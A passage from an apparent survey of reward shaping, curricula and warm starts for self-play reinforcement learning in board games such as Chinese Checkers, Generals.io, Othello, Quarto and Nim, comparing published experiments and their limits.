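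Making the penalty for a lost row equal to the reward for a gained row closes this loophole only if the program does not discount later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a player who gains ten rows and loses them 50 moves later receives 10 points and a discounted penalty of only about 6.05, for a net gain of 3.95. The γ in the potential-based formula removes this net gain by subtracting 0.1 points for every move the player stays ten rows ahead and slightly reducing the reward for the original advance.

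Rewards for events can have a similar effect, because a player can usually repeat the event. *Gym-μRTS*, a test environment built on a simple war game, gives 10 points for a win and 4 for producing a combat unit. Three units are therefore worth more than a win, and *Gym-μRTS* (2021) acknowledges that an agent can get more reward from such behaviour than from winning.

### The 2019 agent that fixed on one piece

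Liu and colleagues also trained a third agent with Q-learning, which estimates Q, the total future reward after each possible move. It updates each estimate using the reward just received and its own estimates for the next position. This agent always trained against the greedy player instead of by self-play, so the problem had only one learner and the original 1999 theorem applied directly.

The agent received a reward for each row it moved a piece forward and a penalty for each row it moved one back, "multiplied by 0.01", plus 10 for winning. The wording does not show whether the factor of 0.01 applies to both kinds of movement or only to the penalty:

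| | 0.01 applies to both | 0.01 applies only to the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One row forward | +0.01 | +1 |
| One row back | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| All 56 rows, without going back | 0.56 | 56 |
| Winning | 10 | 10 |
| Two-row hop forward and back | 0 | 1.98 |

Liu and colleagues call 10 a "very large" reward, which makes sense only if a row is worth much less than a point. On the other hand, they wanted the agent to learn that moving back can help later, and a lighter penalty would help teach that. The first reading seems more likely to me, but I can't confirm it from the text.

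On the first reading, the rewards are close to potential-based shaping. They omit the discount factor and don't cancel the reward for final progress when the game ends, but a loop gives no net reward without discounting, and winning gives far more reward than any amount of progress. On the second reading, an agent could get more reward by hopping back and forth than by winning.

The agent learned to take a small step back when that allowed a longer advance soon after, and it did much better than the greedy player early in the game. Later it concentrated on one piece, and eventually its moves looked random. The greedy player's pieces then blocked the agent's neglected pieces, and the game almost always ended in a tie. Liu and colleagues conclude that Q-learning may not suit the game.

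The training totals also suggest that real wins were rare. Liu and colleagues played about 10 million games and collected about 400 million training examples, one for each move the agent made. That averages 40 moves per game, exactly the agent's move limit, so nearly every game must have run to the limit without a winner. The greedy player usually gets home in about 20 of its own turns. Here it could not if the agent left a piece in its own starting corner, because the rules required all six pieces in a goal corner to belong to the winner.

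The agent therefore had few chances to learn about the 10 points for winning. The reward for gaining rows also gave it little reason to advance the pieces that had fallen behind, since a row was worth the same whichever piece gained it. Discounting future rewards would have made this worse by favouring whichever piece could gain rows soonest.

The reward probably contributed to the failure, but Liu and colleagues did not train a second Q-learning agent with a different reward. The agent may have played the late game poorly simply because it had little data from won endgames, which is the explanation they emphasise.

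### When the right move goes backward

Liu and colleagues give an example of a race that Blue can win only by first moving a piece back so that it can use another piece as a bridge. The move that gains the most ground gets the largest distance reward but loses the race.

Suppose that Blue leads by four rows in such a position, that the backward move gives up one row, and that the greedy move gains two. With potential-based payments and a reward of +1 or −1 for the result, Blue's future rewards are:

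| | Backward move | Greedy move |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for the move itself | −1 | +2 |
| Remaining payments, with the potential zero at the end | −3 | −6 |
| Result | +1 | −1 |
| Total | −3 | −5 |

The backward move is better by 2 points, the same margin as without the distance rewards. A program that has learned to predict the rewards in the second and third rows will choose it. A beginner cannot yet predict them reliably and compares only −1 with +2, so it will usually choose the greedy move. It will find out that the backward move wins only if it sometimes tries that move and follows up correctly.

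If the designer doesn't set the potential to zero at the end of the game, and the game ends right after this move, the greedy move earns more reward because Blue finishes six rows ahead instead of three. More training would then reinforce the mistake.

Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, studied this problem in tasks without an opponent. Their basic distance reward gives 1 for reaching a goal and otherwise subtracts the distance remaining at the end. Reaching the goal still earns the most, so the best strategy is unchanged. However, the reward creates local optima, where every small change in behaviour lowers the reward even though a much better strategy exists.

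In one maze, the agent had to move away from the goal to get around a wall. Trott and colleagues trained it with PPO and the distance reward in five separate runs. It learned to follow a corridor that ended close to the goal, and it never reached the goal. A simulated walking robot in a U-shaped maze got stuck in the same way.

In a third task, the agent got stuck even though it never had to move away from the goal. It had to switch pixels on and off on a 13-by-13 grid until they matched a picture. Early in training, switching on a random pixel usually made the match worse, so the agent soon learned to stop switching pixels and could then make no progress. When Trott and colleagues tried a similar reward for building structures in the video game *Minecraft*, the agent stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 attempts.

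One remedy is to run two attempts from the same starting point with the same strategy. Each attempt earns an extra reward for ending close to the goal and far from where the other attempt ended. This extra reward disappears once both attempts reach the goal. The agent always learns from the attempt that finished further from the goal, but learns from the closer one only if it reached the goal or ended near the other attempt. This makes it harder for the strategy to get stuck in a dead end, and the agent solved the first maze in all five runs.

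These results apply only partly to board games. In self-play, an opponent that learns to punish a poor strategy can push the program to abandon it, which Trott and colleagues mention as an advantage of competitive games. But the opponent must first discover how to punish the strategy. If both sides have learned to avoid backward moves, neither may find the bridge that would beat the other.

### Whose progress the designer pays for

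A distance reward can depend on the lead or only on a player's own progress, and this choice affects blocking. Suppose Blue can break up Red's bridge with a move that sets Blue back one row and will set Red back three. If the reward is based on changes in the lead, Blue gains 2 points. If each player is rewarded only for their own rows, Blue loses 1 point and has a reason to leave the bridge standing. Under this second reward, both players could even score more by building bridges for each other.

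Here are the totals for Blue and Red when a row is worth 0.01 and a win is worth 1. One game ends in a win for Blue, and the other stops at a move limit:

| Payments for progress | Blue wins, 56 rows to 50 | Game stops at 55 rows to 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead, set to zero at the end | 1.00 and −1.00 | 0 and 0 |
| Own rows, set to zero at the end | 1.00 and −1.00 | 0 and 0 |
| Lead, left standing | 1.06 and −1.06 | 0.07 and −0.07 |
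| Own rows, left standing | 1.56 and −0.50 | 0.55 and 0.48 |

Only the last scheme stops the totals from cancelling. When a designer rewards each player for their own rows and sets the potential to zero at the end, the totals still cancel, although the individual rewards do not cancel from move to move. This is consistent with Lu and colleagues' theorem, which allows each player a different potential.

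Training is also harder to monitor when the game is not zero-sum. If each side keeps the reward for the rows it advances, the average reward in self-play is no longer fixed at zero. It rises when both sides get faster or obstruct each other less, so a rising average does not show that the program is getting better at winning.

Designers of video-game programs have subtracted the opponents' reward from the player's, so that one side's gain is again the other's loss. *Dota 2* is a game between two teams of five characters called heroes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) subtracts the enemy team's average reward from each hero's own. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) subtracts the single opponent's reward in one-against-one play in a similar game.

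Subtracting the opponent's reward from each player's own makes the game zero-sum again, but it does not remove loops. If a hop forward and back gives Blue 1.98 points, Red loses the same amount. Red's best response may be to start hopping too, and the two players then compete to hop back and forth faster. The *Dota 2* project based its rewards only loosely on potential-based shaping and acknowledges that the method's guarantees do not apply.

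### Six players and four reward schemes

Gu and Adhikari tried several rewards for the six-player game in *Efficient Learning in Chinese Checkers*. Most of their experiments used a small star-shaped board with three pieces per player, and the program learned by self-play with PPO. On that board, the four schemes were:

| Scheme | Winner | Each loser | Payments during the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-only | +10 | −2 | None |
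| Goal bonus | +10 | −2 | ±0.1 when a piece enters or leaves the goal |
| Movement bonus | +10 | −2 | ±0.001 for moving forward or back |
| Positive-sum | +10 | 0 | Both bonuses |

The win-only scheme is zero-sum, since five losers at −2 balance one winner at +10. Gu and Adhikari chose the positive-sum scheme after finding that agents had difficulty learning from the win-only one. They do not report results for each scheme separately, so it is unclear how much the bonuses helped.

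Removing the penalty for losing may have helped too. Games that reached the turn limit had no winner, so under the win-only scheme a player about to lose could save 2 points by dragging the game out. Under the positive-sum scheme, losing and reaching the turn limit both earned zero reward, apart from the small bonuses, so stalling had almost no value.

The bonuses were tiny compared with the reward for winning. Moving all three pieces into the goal earned 0.3 points. A player's pieces have to advance a total of 20 rows on this board, and doing so in single steps earned 0.02 points altogether.

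Longer games tended to earn larger rewards even though the play was worse, so Gu and Adhikari judged their agents by win rate. They do not explain why longer games earned more, but the movement bonus may be part of the reason. As they describe it, the bonus is the same for any forward move, and each hop counts as one move. A two-row hop then earns 0.001 points, while two single steps earn 0.002, so advancing slowly earns more. A piece could also take two steps forward and hop back for a net gain of 0.001 points. Matching the reward for a win would take 10,000 such loops, far more than the limit of about 200 turns allowed.

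The agents beat their random opponents mostly by moving one piece home, then the next. The best agent needed about 20 turns, the same as a player who walks each piece home without hopping. Gu and Adhikari estimate that the best use of hops would save only a couple of turns on such a small board, so the agent had little reason to coordinate its pieces. They suspect the agent mostly ignored its opponents.

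Like the 2019 Q-learning agent, this agent received a separate reward for each piece's progress and tended to concentrate on one piece at a time. The similarity suggests that the reward caused the habit, but without a comparable agent trained only on wins, the habit could just as well come from the small board and the weak opponents. On larger boards, pieces often got stuck or blocked other players' goals, and most games ended without a winner.

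## Progress rewards added to a real win: the comparisons

Liu and colleagues never trained two agents that differed only in their reward, but researchers working on other games have. In most of these comparisons, both agents get a reward for winning, and one also gets a reward for some form of progress. The most careful comparison comes from Generals.io, an online strategy game.

### Generals.io: a lead that shrinks with training

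In the two-player version of Generals.io, each player starts on a grid with one base, called a general. Players build up armies, spread across the grid and win by capturing the opponent's general. Armies grow faster the more cells their owner holds. Land and army size are therefore natural measures of progress, but a player with less of both can still win with a surprise attack, especially since players see only their own cells and the cells next to them.

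Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, first trained a network to imitate strong human players, using about 16,000 games, and then improved it through self-play with PPO. They added potential-based shaping, which leaves the best strategies unchanged, with the potential

Φ = 0.3 · land + 0.3 · army + 0.4 · castles.

Each term is the logarithm of the ratio between the player's total and the opponent's, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. (Castles are cells that produce extra troops.)

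The agent trained with shaping won 71.9% of 2,000 games against one trained without it, a lead of about 160 Elo points. The agent without shaping soon settled into massing its army and attacking, which experienced players could fend off. The shaped agent took fewer risks and built up an advantage in land and troops.

The margin of error on that win rate is 2.1 percentage points, but it accounts only for chance in those 2,000 games. Straka and Schmid don't report repeating the training, so another pair of runs might have produced quite a different gap. The benefit also looks smaller against a third opponent, the network that had only imitated humans. The agent without shaping won 68.8% of those games and the shaped agent won 73.6%, a difference of only about 40 Elo points. Much of the larger gap may come from the shaped agent playing well against one aggressive style.

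Straka and Schmid, now working with Viliam Lisý, ran a better comparison for *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. They trained eight agents from random weights, four with a win-only reward and four with shaping. The new potential left out castles:

Φ = 0.3 · log(a/a′)/log 1.6 + 0.3 · log(l/l′)/log 1.3

Here a and l are the player's army and land, and a′ and l′ are the opponent's. Both fractions are limited to the range from −1 to 1. A player with 110 cells to the opponent's 100, and an equal army, has a potential of about 0.11. The maximum potential is 0.6, which requires 60% more troops and 30% more land than the opponent, while winning gives a reward of 1. The potential drops to zero when the game ends, so the shaped agents lose whatever reward they have gained for land and troops.

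The eight agents used the same network, boards, training settings and curriculum. The curriculum starts the two generals close together and places them further apart as the agent improves. The comparison therefore shows what shaping adds to a curriculum, but not whether shaping could replace one.

| Stage of training | Average lead of the shaped agents |
|---|---|
| First 1,500 iterations | Negative |
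| 5,000 iterations (24 hours) | 149 Elo points |
| 10,000 iterations (48 hours) | 93 Elo points |

The three researchers do not explain why shaping was a handicap at the very beginning. It may be because the generals are only two to six steps apart in the curriculum's first stage, so a quick attack wins and collecting land is a distraction.

After 48 hours, two of the four shaped agents were well ahead of the win-only agents with the same random seeds, and the other two were about level. The leads were 219, 152, 2 and −1 points. Their average has a standard error of about 55 points, so with only four pairs the true lead at that stage could be anywhere from nothing to about 200 points or more. The evidence for a lead after 24 hours is stronger, because the shaped agent was ahead in every pair from iteration 2,500 to iteration 6,000.

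The final agent used the win-only reward, a larger network and full-size boards. It trained for a week on four GPUs and played about 40 billion turns, compared with 2.6 billion for each agent in the reward comparison. Its self-play games averaged about 730 turns, with a single reward of +1 or −1 at the end.

The agent then played on the public Generals.io ladder for two months and ranked first in all ten weekly standings. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games. It won 189 games and lost 67 against the player the community regards as the best ever. It also beat the shaped agent from 2025 by 22 games to 1, and the single loss came from a connection failure.

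This agent shows that a long game doesn't need a progress reward, at least with a curriculum and this much training. Shaping might still have helped, but nobody trained a shaped agent for the same week to find out. The researchers expect the gap to keep narrowing with more training, but they haven't tested this.

Its success also casts some doubt on the explanation for the 2025 result. The earlier win-only agent's aggressive style might have disappeared with longer training. That agent trained for at most 36 hours on a much slower simulator. At the simulator's benchmark speed of 3,500 turns a second, it could have played about 450 million turns, roughly 1% of what the 2026 agent played.

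### Fading out a progress reward

If a progress reward helps mostly at the start, a designer can switch it off later. Bansal and colleagues (2017) did this in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, where simulated robots learned contests such as sumo wrestling through self-play. The reward was a mixture,

α · (reward for basic movement) + (1 − α) · (result of the contest),

and α fell steadily from 1 to 0 during the early part of training. The robots first learned to stand and move, and after that only winning counted.

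Fading doesn't require the designer to get the formula for potential-based shaping right. A formula that rewards hopping back and forth is harmful while it lasts, but once α reaches zero, the agent gets no reward for the loop. The final reward depends only on winning, so the strategies that maximize it are the best strategies in the game.

The program may not find those strategies, though, because it can keep a habit, such as never moving backward, after the reward that produced it is gone. The value network also has to keep correcting its predictions while α changes, because the same position leads to a different total reward from one week of training to the next. Potential-based shaping avoids this second problem because its formula stays fixed.

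### Othello: a potential inside the search

An AlphaZero-style program labels every position with the result of the whole game, so rewards after each move are of little use to it. In *Integrating Potential-Based Reward Shaping into AlphaZero*, Boeckx and Neyt (2026) tested two other ways of using a potential in Othello. Their potential is a weighted sum of seven features that Othello players care about, including the number of discs, the number of available moves and the corners held.

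One method changes the tree search. When the search reaches a new position s from its parent position, the program replaces the network's estimate v with

v + 0.15 · (Φ(s) − Φ(parent)).

This makes the search favour moves that improve the potential. The outcome labels still record only who won.

The theorem about safe shaping doesn't cover this adjustment. In a correctly shaped game, the shaping rewards along a line of play cancel against the potential subtracted later, so shaping would not affect the choice of move. The adjustment affects the search only because it leaves out that cancellation.

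It can therefore steer the program towards moves that look good but lose. The value network is partly protected because its labels are real results, but the policy network learns from the search's visit counts and so picks up the bias.

The other method gives the network a third output, next to its move probabilities and value estimate, that predicts the potential. Training adds the squared error of this prediction to the loss, with a weight that falls from 1 to 0.1 over the first 20 rounds. The program could calculate the potential directly, so the prediction is useful only if learning to spot safe corners and vulnerable discs also helps the network judge positions. KataGo similarly trains its network to predict who owns each point on a Go board. An extra prediction task like this, called an auxiliary target, doesn't change the program's objective.

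Boeckx and Neyt counted the rounds of training each version needed to win 75% of its games against Edax, a strong Othello program, at a superhuman setting. They turned off all the additions during these test games:

| Version | Training needed, compared with plain AlphaZero |
|---|---|
| Potential in the search | Slightly more |
| Potential as an extra output | Usually slightly less |
| Both | Less at every search setting tested |

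The advantage of using both shrank as the number of simulations per move grew. Boeckx and Neyt suggest that a program with a deeper search finds good strategies without guidance.

The evidence is thin because the paper doesn't report repeating any of the runs, and the differences were mostly small. Oddly, the search adjustment hurt on its own but helped in combination. The paper doesn't explain why, and chance could account for it. Guidance is also least needed in a game like Othello, where every match produces a real result.

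### Quarto: a huge gap with an unclear opponent

A student project on the board game Quarto produced a much larger difference. Quarto has 16 pieces, each with four two-way attributes, such as tall or short and light or dark. A player places a piece chosen by the opponent and wins by completing a line of four pieces that share an attribute. The board has 16 squares, so every game ends.

The students trained agents with PPO. The win-only version received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The other version received:

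- +10 for a win and −10 for a loss
- +2 for creating a threat to complete a line, and +2 for blocking one
- −10 for handing the opponent a piece that wins at once
- a penalty of 0.5 for every turn played.

These were the resulting win rates:

| Opponent during training | Win-only | With progress rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Random player | 50.3% | 78.6% |
| Itself | 27.7% | 98.6% |

The write-up gives one result for each version, doesn't mention repeated runs, and doesn't identify the opponent the self-play agents faced in the test. If that opponent moved at random, the win-only agent played worse than chance, since it lost 70% of its games. An uninformative reward alone would leave an agent at about 50% against such an opponent, so something else probably went wrong in that run. The 98.6% result is also hard to interpret. Those games lasted fewer than six turns on average, and the agent created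 a threat in only about one game in five, so the opponent may have been giving away wins.

The students also tried several settings for their progress rewards and kept those with the highest win rate, but they did no comparable tuning for the win-only agent. An earlier win-only program for Quarto reached a win rate similar to the best shaped agent's, but it took 120 million training steps instead of 1.2 million. If the two tests are comparable, the progress rewards greatly reduced the training needed without making the final agent stronger.

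One of the rejected settings shows how a reward for progress can compete with winning. The agent received 6 points for creating a threat and 7 for blocking one, so two blocks earned more than a win. Its win rate peaked at about 75% and then fell, while its total reward kept rising, because it had learned to prolong games to create and block more threats.

### Tetris Link: faster convergence to weak play

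Tetris Link is a board game in which players drop blocks into an upright grid 10 squares wide and 20 high. A player scores a point for each block in a connected group of at least three, and loses points for leaving holes. The game ends when no block fits, and the player with the higher score wins.

Müller-Brockhausen, Preuss and Plaat (2021), in *A New Challenge*, compared three rewards for a self-play agent trained with PPO. One was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Another was the player's score divided by 100. The third, which they call guided, added the size of the player's connected groups to the score before dividing, and subtracted a small penalty for attempting illegal moves. They trained each agent until it played the same game three times in a row, or for at most 10,000 steps:

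| Reward | Average steps before games repeated | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Guided | 3,183 | −5.6 |
| Score | 6,214 | −6.9 |
| Win or loss | No repetition within 10,000 | −12.3 |

The researchers concluded that the guided reward worked best and that the win-only reward seemed unfit for training. The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. A program that repeats one game has stopped exploring, but it may still play badly. The average score favours agents trained to raise it, and the researchers report no matches between the three agents. A game lasts about 37 turns, so 10,000 steps amount to only a few hundred games, which give too few wins and losses for most programs to learn much from.

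Müller-Brockhausen and colleagues used the guided reward for their longer training runs, some of which lasted over a million steps. Those agents still finished a tournament behind all three hand-written players, which themselves lost most of their games against people. The faster start did not lead to strong play, but without a long win-only run for comparison, we can't tell whether the reward was the cause.

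They also trained an agent to set the weights in a hand-written player. Its reward was

(own score − opponent's score + number of connected blocks) / 100.

The agent learned to concentrate on blocking the opponent. Its reward was mostly positive, but it rarely won. Müller-Brockhausen and colleagues blame the subtraction of the opponent's score. The bonus for connected blocks probably contributed, because it can make the reward positive even when the player loses. A player who is five points behind but has ten connected blocks gets a reward of +0.05.

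### Nim: a clear result that a network cannot learn from

A win-only reward gives a consistent signal in any game that always ends, but some of these games, such as Nim, are still hard to learn. In Nim, a children's game, players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

Nim has a simple solution based on writing the heap sizes in binary and counting the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against perfect play, and otherwise that player can win. For example, heaps of 1, 3 and 5 are 001, 011 and 101 in binary, so the columns contain one, one and three 1s. The player to move can win by reducing the heap of 5 to 2, which makes every count even.

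In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. With five heaps, the program learned the winning opening move and gave it a probability of 98%. With seven heaps, the value network rated every opening move as about even. Three of those moves win, but the search did not settle on any of them even after 4 million simulations.

Zhou and Riis also measured how often the value network correctly predicted which player could win:

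| Heaps | Possible positions | Accuracy of the value network | Accuracy of always predicting a win for the player to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Just over 60% | 93% |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50% | 94% |

The last column follows from the rule above and is not in their paper. With five heaps, for example, exactly one of the ten possible sizes of the fifth heap makes the position lost, for any sizes of the first four. The accuracy of 90% is therefore weaker evidence of learning than it looks, and the larger networks did worse than always guessing the same result would on a random sample of positions.

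To test whether the reward was responsible, Zhou and Riis changed the game so that each player could take counters only from their own heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time and outlast the opponent. With the same reward, search and network, the program learned this within ten rounds of training. The new game is far easier, so the test does not isolate one cause, but it shows that the training program worked.

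They also replaced the networks with tables that store a separate entry for every position. On five heaps, the policy table picked a winning move about twice as often as the policy network. The value table was no more accurate than the value network, so this experiment suggests the network was the problem only in choosing moves.

Their explanation is that the solution to Nim depends on parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even, which is hard for neural networks to learn. A single counter can change the result, so similar positions often have opposite values. Unlike in most board games, a network can therefore learn little about a position from its neighbours.

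This also changes the effect of wrong labels. Zhou and Riis describe an earlier experiment in which a network learned nothing about the parity of 100-bit strings once more than 5% of the labels were wrong. If wrong labels only diluted the signal, a 5% error rate would require about 1.2 times as many games. That calculation assumes that the network can average over many examples of the same or similar positions. A Chinese Checkers network usually can, because moving one piece by one row rarely changes who is winning.

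A progress reward would be unlikely to help the Nim program. If some counters are hidden, the visible ones do not show who is winning, so simple measures such as the number of counters left are a poor guide. Shaping needs a score that is at least roughly related to winning. Distance in a race game is such a score, though there are exceptions.

### Chomp and Connect Four: training on the right moves

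In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it along with every square below it and to its right. The player who has to take the top-left square loses. Each move shrinks the board, so the game always ends with a winner.

Kong and colleagues, who trained the Connect Four program described earlier, also trained an AlphaZero-style program on Chomp with a win-only reward. Its sample games on square boards were perfect. Square boards have an easy winning strategy, which is to take the square diagonally next to the top-left corner and then mirror the opponent's moves. On boards one square longer than they were wide, the program made a mistake on its first move.

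The researchers then added an auxiliary target. For each position that a perfect solver had labeled, the loss included the extra term

−Σ q(a) log p(a),

where p(a) is the network's probability for move a, and q spreads nearly all its weight over the solver's best moves. This term pushes the network's probabilities towards those moves. The search and the reward stayed the same. They tested each version in 60 games drawn from three training runs, and counted how many moves agreed with the solver:

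| Board | Win-only | With the solver's moves | Games without a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | 60.9% | 94.8% | 0, then 34 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | 47.4% | 100% | 0, then 60 of 60 |

Play improved much less in Connect Four. The added target delayed the first mistake from about the first move to about the fifth, but all 60 games still contained at least one mistake.

The program with the perfect score on the larger Chomp board did not play perfectly from every position. From 35 positions reached by random moves, it matched the solver 83% of the time, compared with 40% for the version rewarded only for winning. Like the Chinese Checkers agent on the 4-by-4 board, it had learned the games it usually played better than the game as a whole.

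These results show how much an auxiliary target can add when it contains the right answers. They are weak evidence of what a progress score would do, because a progress score is often wrong, while a solver's moves are correct in every position. The extra output in the Othello experiment is closer to what a designer of an unsolved game could use, but it had a far smaller effect. Kong and colleagues also kept the amount of search fixed, so more simulations might have closed part of the gap without a solver.

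### Gains that come early and cheaply

Progress rewards helped most where the program had little training or little search. In Generals.io, the average lead fell by more than a third during the second day. In Othello, the benefit shrank as the search grew. The Quarto result came from a program trained for one-hundredth as many steps as an earlier win-only program.

This pattern fits the theory that potential-based shaping acts like a better starting guess, which matters less as a program gains experience. The Othello researchers argue that the starting guess also matters less with search, because the program can check a move by looking ahead instead of relying on its initial estimate.

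None of these studies trained both versions until they stopped improving, so the advantage might not disappear completely. Two of the four shaped Generals.io agents still led by more than 150 points after 48 hours. A better start can also have lasting effects if it keeps a program from settling into a poor style of play, which is how Straka and Schmid interpreted their 2025 result.

More importantly for the Chinese Checkers experiment, nobody tested a progress reward in a game where untrained players almost never win, the situation Liu and colleagues faced on the 49-slot board. In all of these comparisons, the win-only program could reach real wins from the beginning. Othello, Quarto and Tetris Link always end. The 2025 Generals.io agents started from human play, and the 2026 agents started with the two generals a few steps apart.

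## Making wins reachable: curricula and warm starts

Designers can also leave the reward unchanged and change the training games so that even a beginner wins some of them. A curriculum can start games close to a win and move the start further back as the program improves. A warm start gives the program some skill before self-play begins. With both methods, the outcome labels still come from real wins.

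### Starting the bases close together

The 2026 Generals.io agent, which reached the top of the public ladder after training on a win-only reward, relied on a curriculum. In the full game, the two bases are at least 17 steps apart. According to *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, an untrained player rarely captures a base that far away, so wins are too rare for learning to start.

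Distance matters partly because a random player's army shrinks as it moves. A player can send either half of the units on a cell or all but one of them to the next cell. If a random player picks each option equally often, about half of its moves halve the army. An army that marched straight to a base 17 steps away, without reinforcements, would arrive with less than 1/300 of its units. Over four steps, it would keep about a quarter.

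The curriculum therefore starts with the bases almost next to each other:

| Stage | Steps between the bases |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2–6 |
| 2 | 4–8 |
| 3 | 6–13 |
| 4 | 11–17 |
| 5 (full game) | 17–28 |

The agent moves to the next stage when it wins at least 60% of 512 test games against an opponent that moves at random. This is a low bar because a random opponent poses little threat. A game that reaches 2,048 turns counts as a draw, so the test mainly measures whether the agent can find and take the enemy base. Self-play then provides stronger opponents.

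The researchers write that training at full distance from the beginning "is not effective", but they give no results for such a run, so the size of the curriculum's benefit is unknown. The curriculum didn't guarantee a quick start. In a separate experiment, they trained agents on only the quarter of moves with the largest estimated advantages, positive or negative. Two of the five runs plateaued early, for about 16 and 20 hours, before they improved. The researchers don't say whether those runs were stuck at a particular stage.

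### Learning the end of the game first

In *Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum* (West, Maire and colleagues, 2019), the program played whole games but at first trained only on the final part of each one.

West and colleagues argue that early in a game, a short tree search rarely reaches a terminal position, so an untrained network would learn only from its own noise. They call the resulting training examples "uninformed". Near the end of a game, the search reaches real wins and losses, which override the network's mistakes.

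They tested the idea on Reversi, which is nearly the same game as Othello, and on a simplified version of Racing Kings, a chess variant in which the first player to get their king to the far side of the board wins. The share of each game that they used grew on a fixed schedule:

| Passes through the training data so far | Racing Kings | Reversi |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Last 10% | Last 25% |
| 1–99 | Last 33% | Last 50% |
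| 100–499 | Last 50% | Last 75% |
| 500–799 | Last 66% | Whole game |
| 800–999 | Last 80% | Whole game |
| 1,000 or more | Whole game | Whole game |

The program made 20 passes after each round of self-play, so the Racing Kings schedule took 50 rounds. It picked the moves before the cut-off at random, which was faster than searching for good ones.

In both games, the program with the curriculum was stronger early in training than an otherwise identical program without one. Part of this lead came from the time the curriculum saved. But the program with the curriculum was also ahead after the same number of training steps, which suggests that the remaining examples were better on average. After the same number of passes, the two programs were mostly about equally strong, even though the curriculum had discarded much of the data, so the discarded positions can't have contributed much.

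In Racing Kings, the program without the curriculum caught up after roughly 4,000 minutes, before either had clearly stopped improving. In some runs, the program with the curriculum got worse for a while around the last schedule changes. West and colleagues chose their schedules more or less by hand and don't consider them optimal. The program overfits to endgames and loses useful data if the schedule moves too slowly, and it trains on uninformed examples again if the schedule moves too fast.

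A later method makes the transition gradual. Björnsson, Jónsson and Jónsson, in *Expediting Self-Play Learning in AlphaZero-Style Game-Playing Agents*, keep every position but give the early ones less search and less influence on training. For move m of a Connect Four game, they calculate a weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(ρ − m/3)),

where ρ falls from 10.5 to −4 over 100 rounds of training, slowly at first and then faster. The program runs 600w simulations before the move, or 20 if that is more. These are the resulting numbers of simulations:

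| Move | First round | Halfway | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 600 |
| 20 | 20 | 269 | 600 |
| 30 | 227 | 575 | 600 |
| 40 | 567 | 599 | 600 |

The weight also multiplies the position's loss, so a position that got little search has little effect on the network.

Connect Four is solved, so Björnsson and colleagues could check the outcome labels. The labels were more accurate later in the game, especially in the first rounds of training. Of the programs they compared, only those that gave later positions more weight learned to play almost as well as a perfect player.

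They also tested Breakthrough, the race game whose pieces only move forward. The weighted program needed about 20% of the standard program's simulations to reach the same strength. It learned twice as fast as the next best program, which ran more simulations per move as training went on. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the other methods mostly ran with default settings and the paper doesn't mention repeated training runs.

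Endgame-first training depends on games finishing, as they always do in Connect Four, Breakthrough and Reversi. In the 2019 Chinese Checkers run that started from scratch, almost every game stopped at the move limit, and the last 10% of an unfinished game is no closer to a win than the first 10%. The Generals.io curriculum solves this problem by changing where games begin.

### Restarting from misjudged positions

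Once a program wins regularly, its designer can instead choose starting positions that train it on what it still gets wrong. An AlphaZero-style program normally begins every game from the same position and spends much of its time on openings it already plays well.

Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, look for positions with high regret, which they define as the squared difference between the search's values and the final result, averaged from that position to the end of the game. Suppose the search rated a player's last three moves at 0.8, 0.6 and −0.2, and the player then lost, which scores −1. The regret is (1.8² + 1.6² + 0.8²)/3, or about 2.1. If the search had predicted the loss, with values of −0.8, −0.9 and −1, the regret would be about 0.02.

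The program keeps a list of 100 high-regret positions and starts half of its games from one of them. A position with 20% more regret than another is about six times as likely to be chosen. After each replay, the program averages the position's old and new regret, so the position drops down the list as the program learns to handle it. An extra network output also picks out promising positions that came up in the search but not in the game.

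Tsai and colleagues compared this with plain AlphaZero and with Go-Exploit, an earlier method that restarts from past positions chosen at random. After 300 rounds of training, the leads in Elo points were:

| Game | Over AlphaZero | Over Go-Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Go, 9 by 9 | 76 | 96 |
| Othello, 10 by 10 | 70 | 50 |
| Hex, 11 by 11 | 84 | 122 |

The average lead over AlphaZero was 77 points, or a score of about 61%. Go-Exploit was ahead of AlphaZero early in training, but its lead faded, and it finished behind in Go and Hex. Tsai and colleagues suggest that choosing positions at random works well while a program misjudges many of them, but mostly misses the program's mistakes once it is stronger and few remain.

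Regret-guided restarts also improved a 9-by-9 Go program that was already strong. With continued training, its win rate against KataGo rose from 69.3% to 78.2%. The same amount of extra training with plain AlphaZero or Go-Exploit left the win rate nearly unchanged, at 70.2% and 69.2% respectively. Regret-guided restarts made each round of training about 25% slower with a small network and about 3% slower with a larger one.

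These results don't help the program get its first wins, because it can calculate regret only after a game has a result. Regret-guided restarts could follow a curriculum like the one for Generals.io, but they couldn't replace it.

### Giving the first player some skill

A warm start improves play early in training without changing the starting position. *Warm-Start AlphaZero Self-Play Search Enhancements* (Wang, Preuss and Plaat, 2020) does this with older search techniques that don't need a trained network. It uses them for only the first 5 of 100 rounds, then switches to the normal AlphaZero search.

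One technique, the rollout, plays the game out at random, as older tree-search programs did, and uses the result in place of the network's estimate. With another, called RAVE, the program also counts a simulation's result towards playing a move now if that move appears later in the simulation. Wang and colleagues tried both techniques separately and together. In some versions, they also mixed in the network's estimate and increased its share each round.

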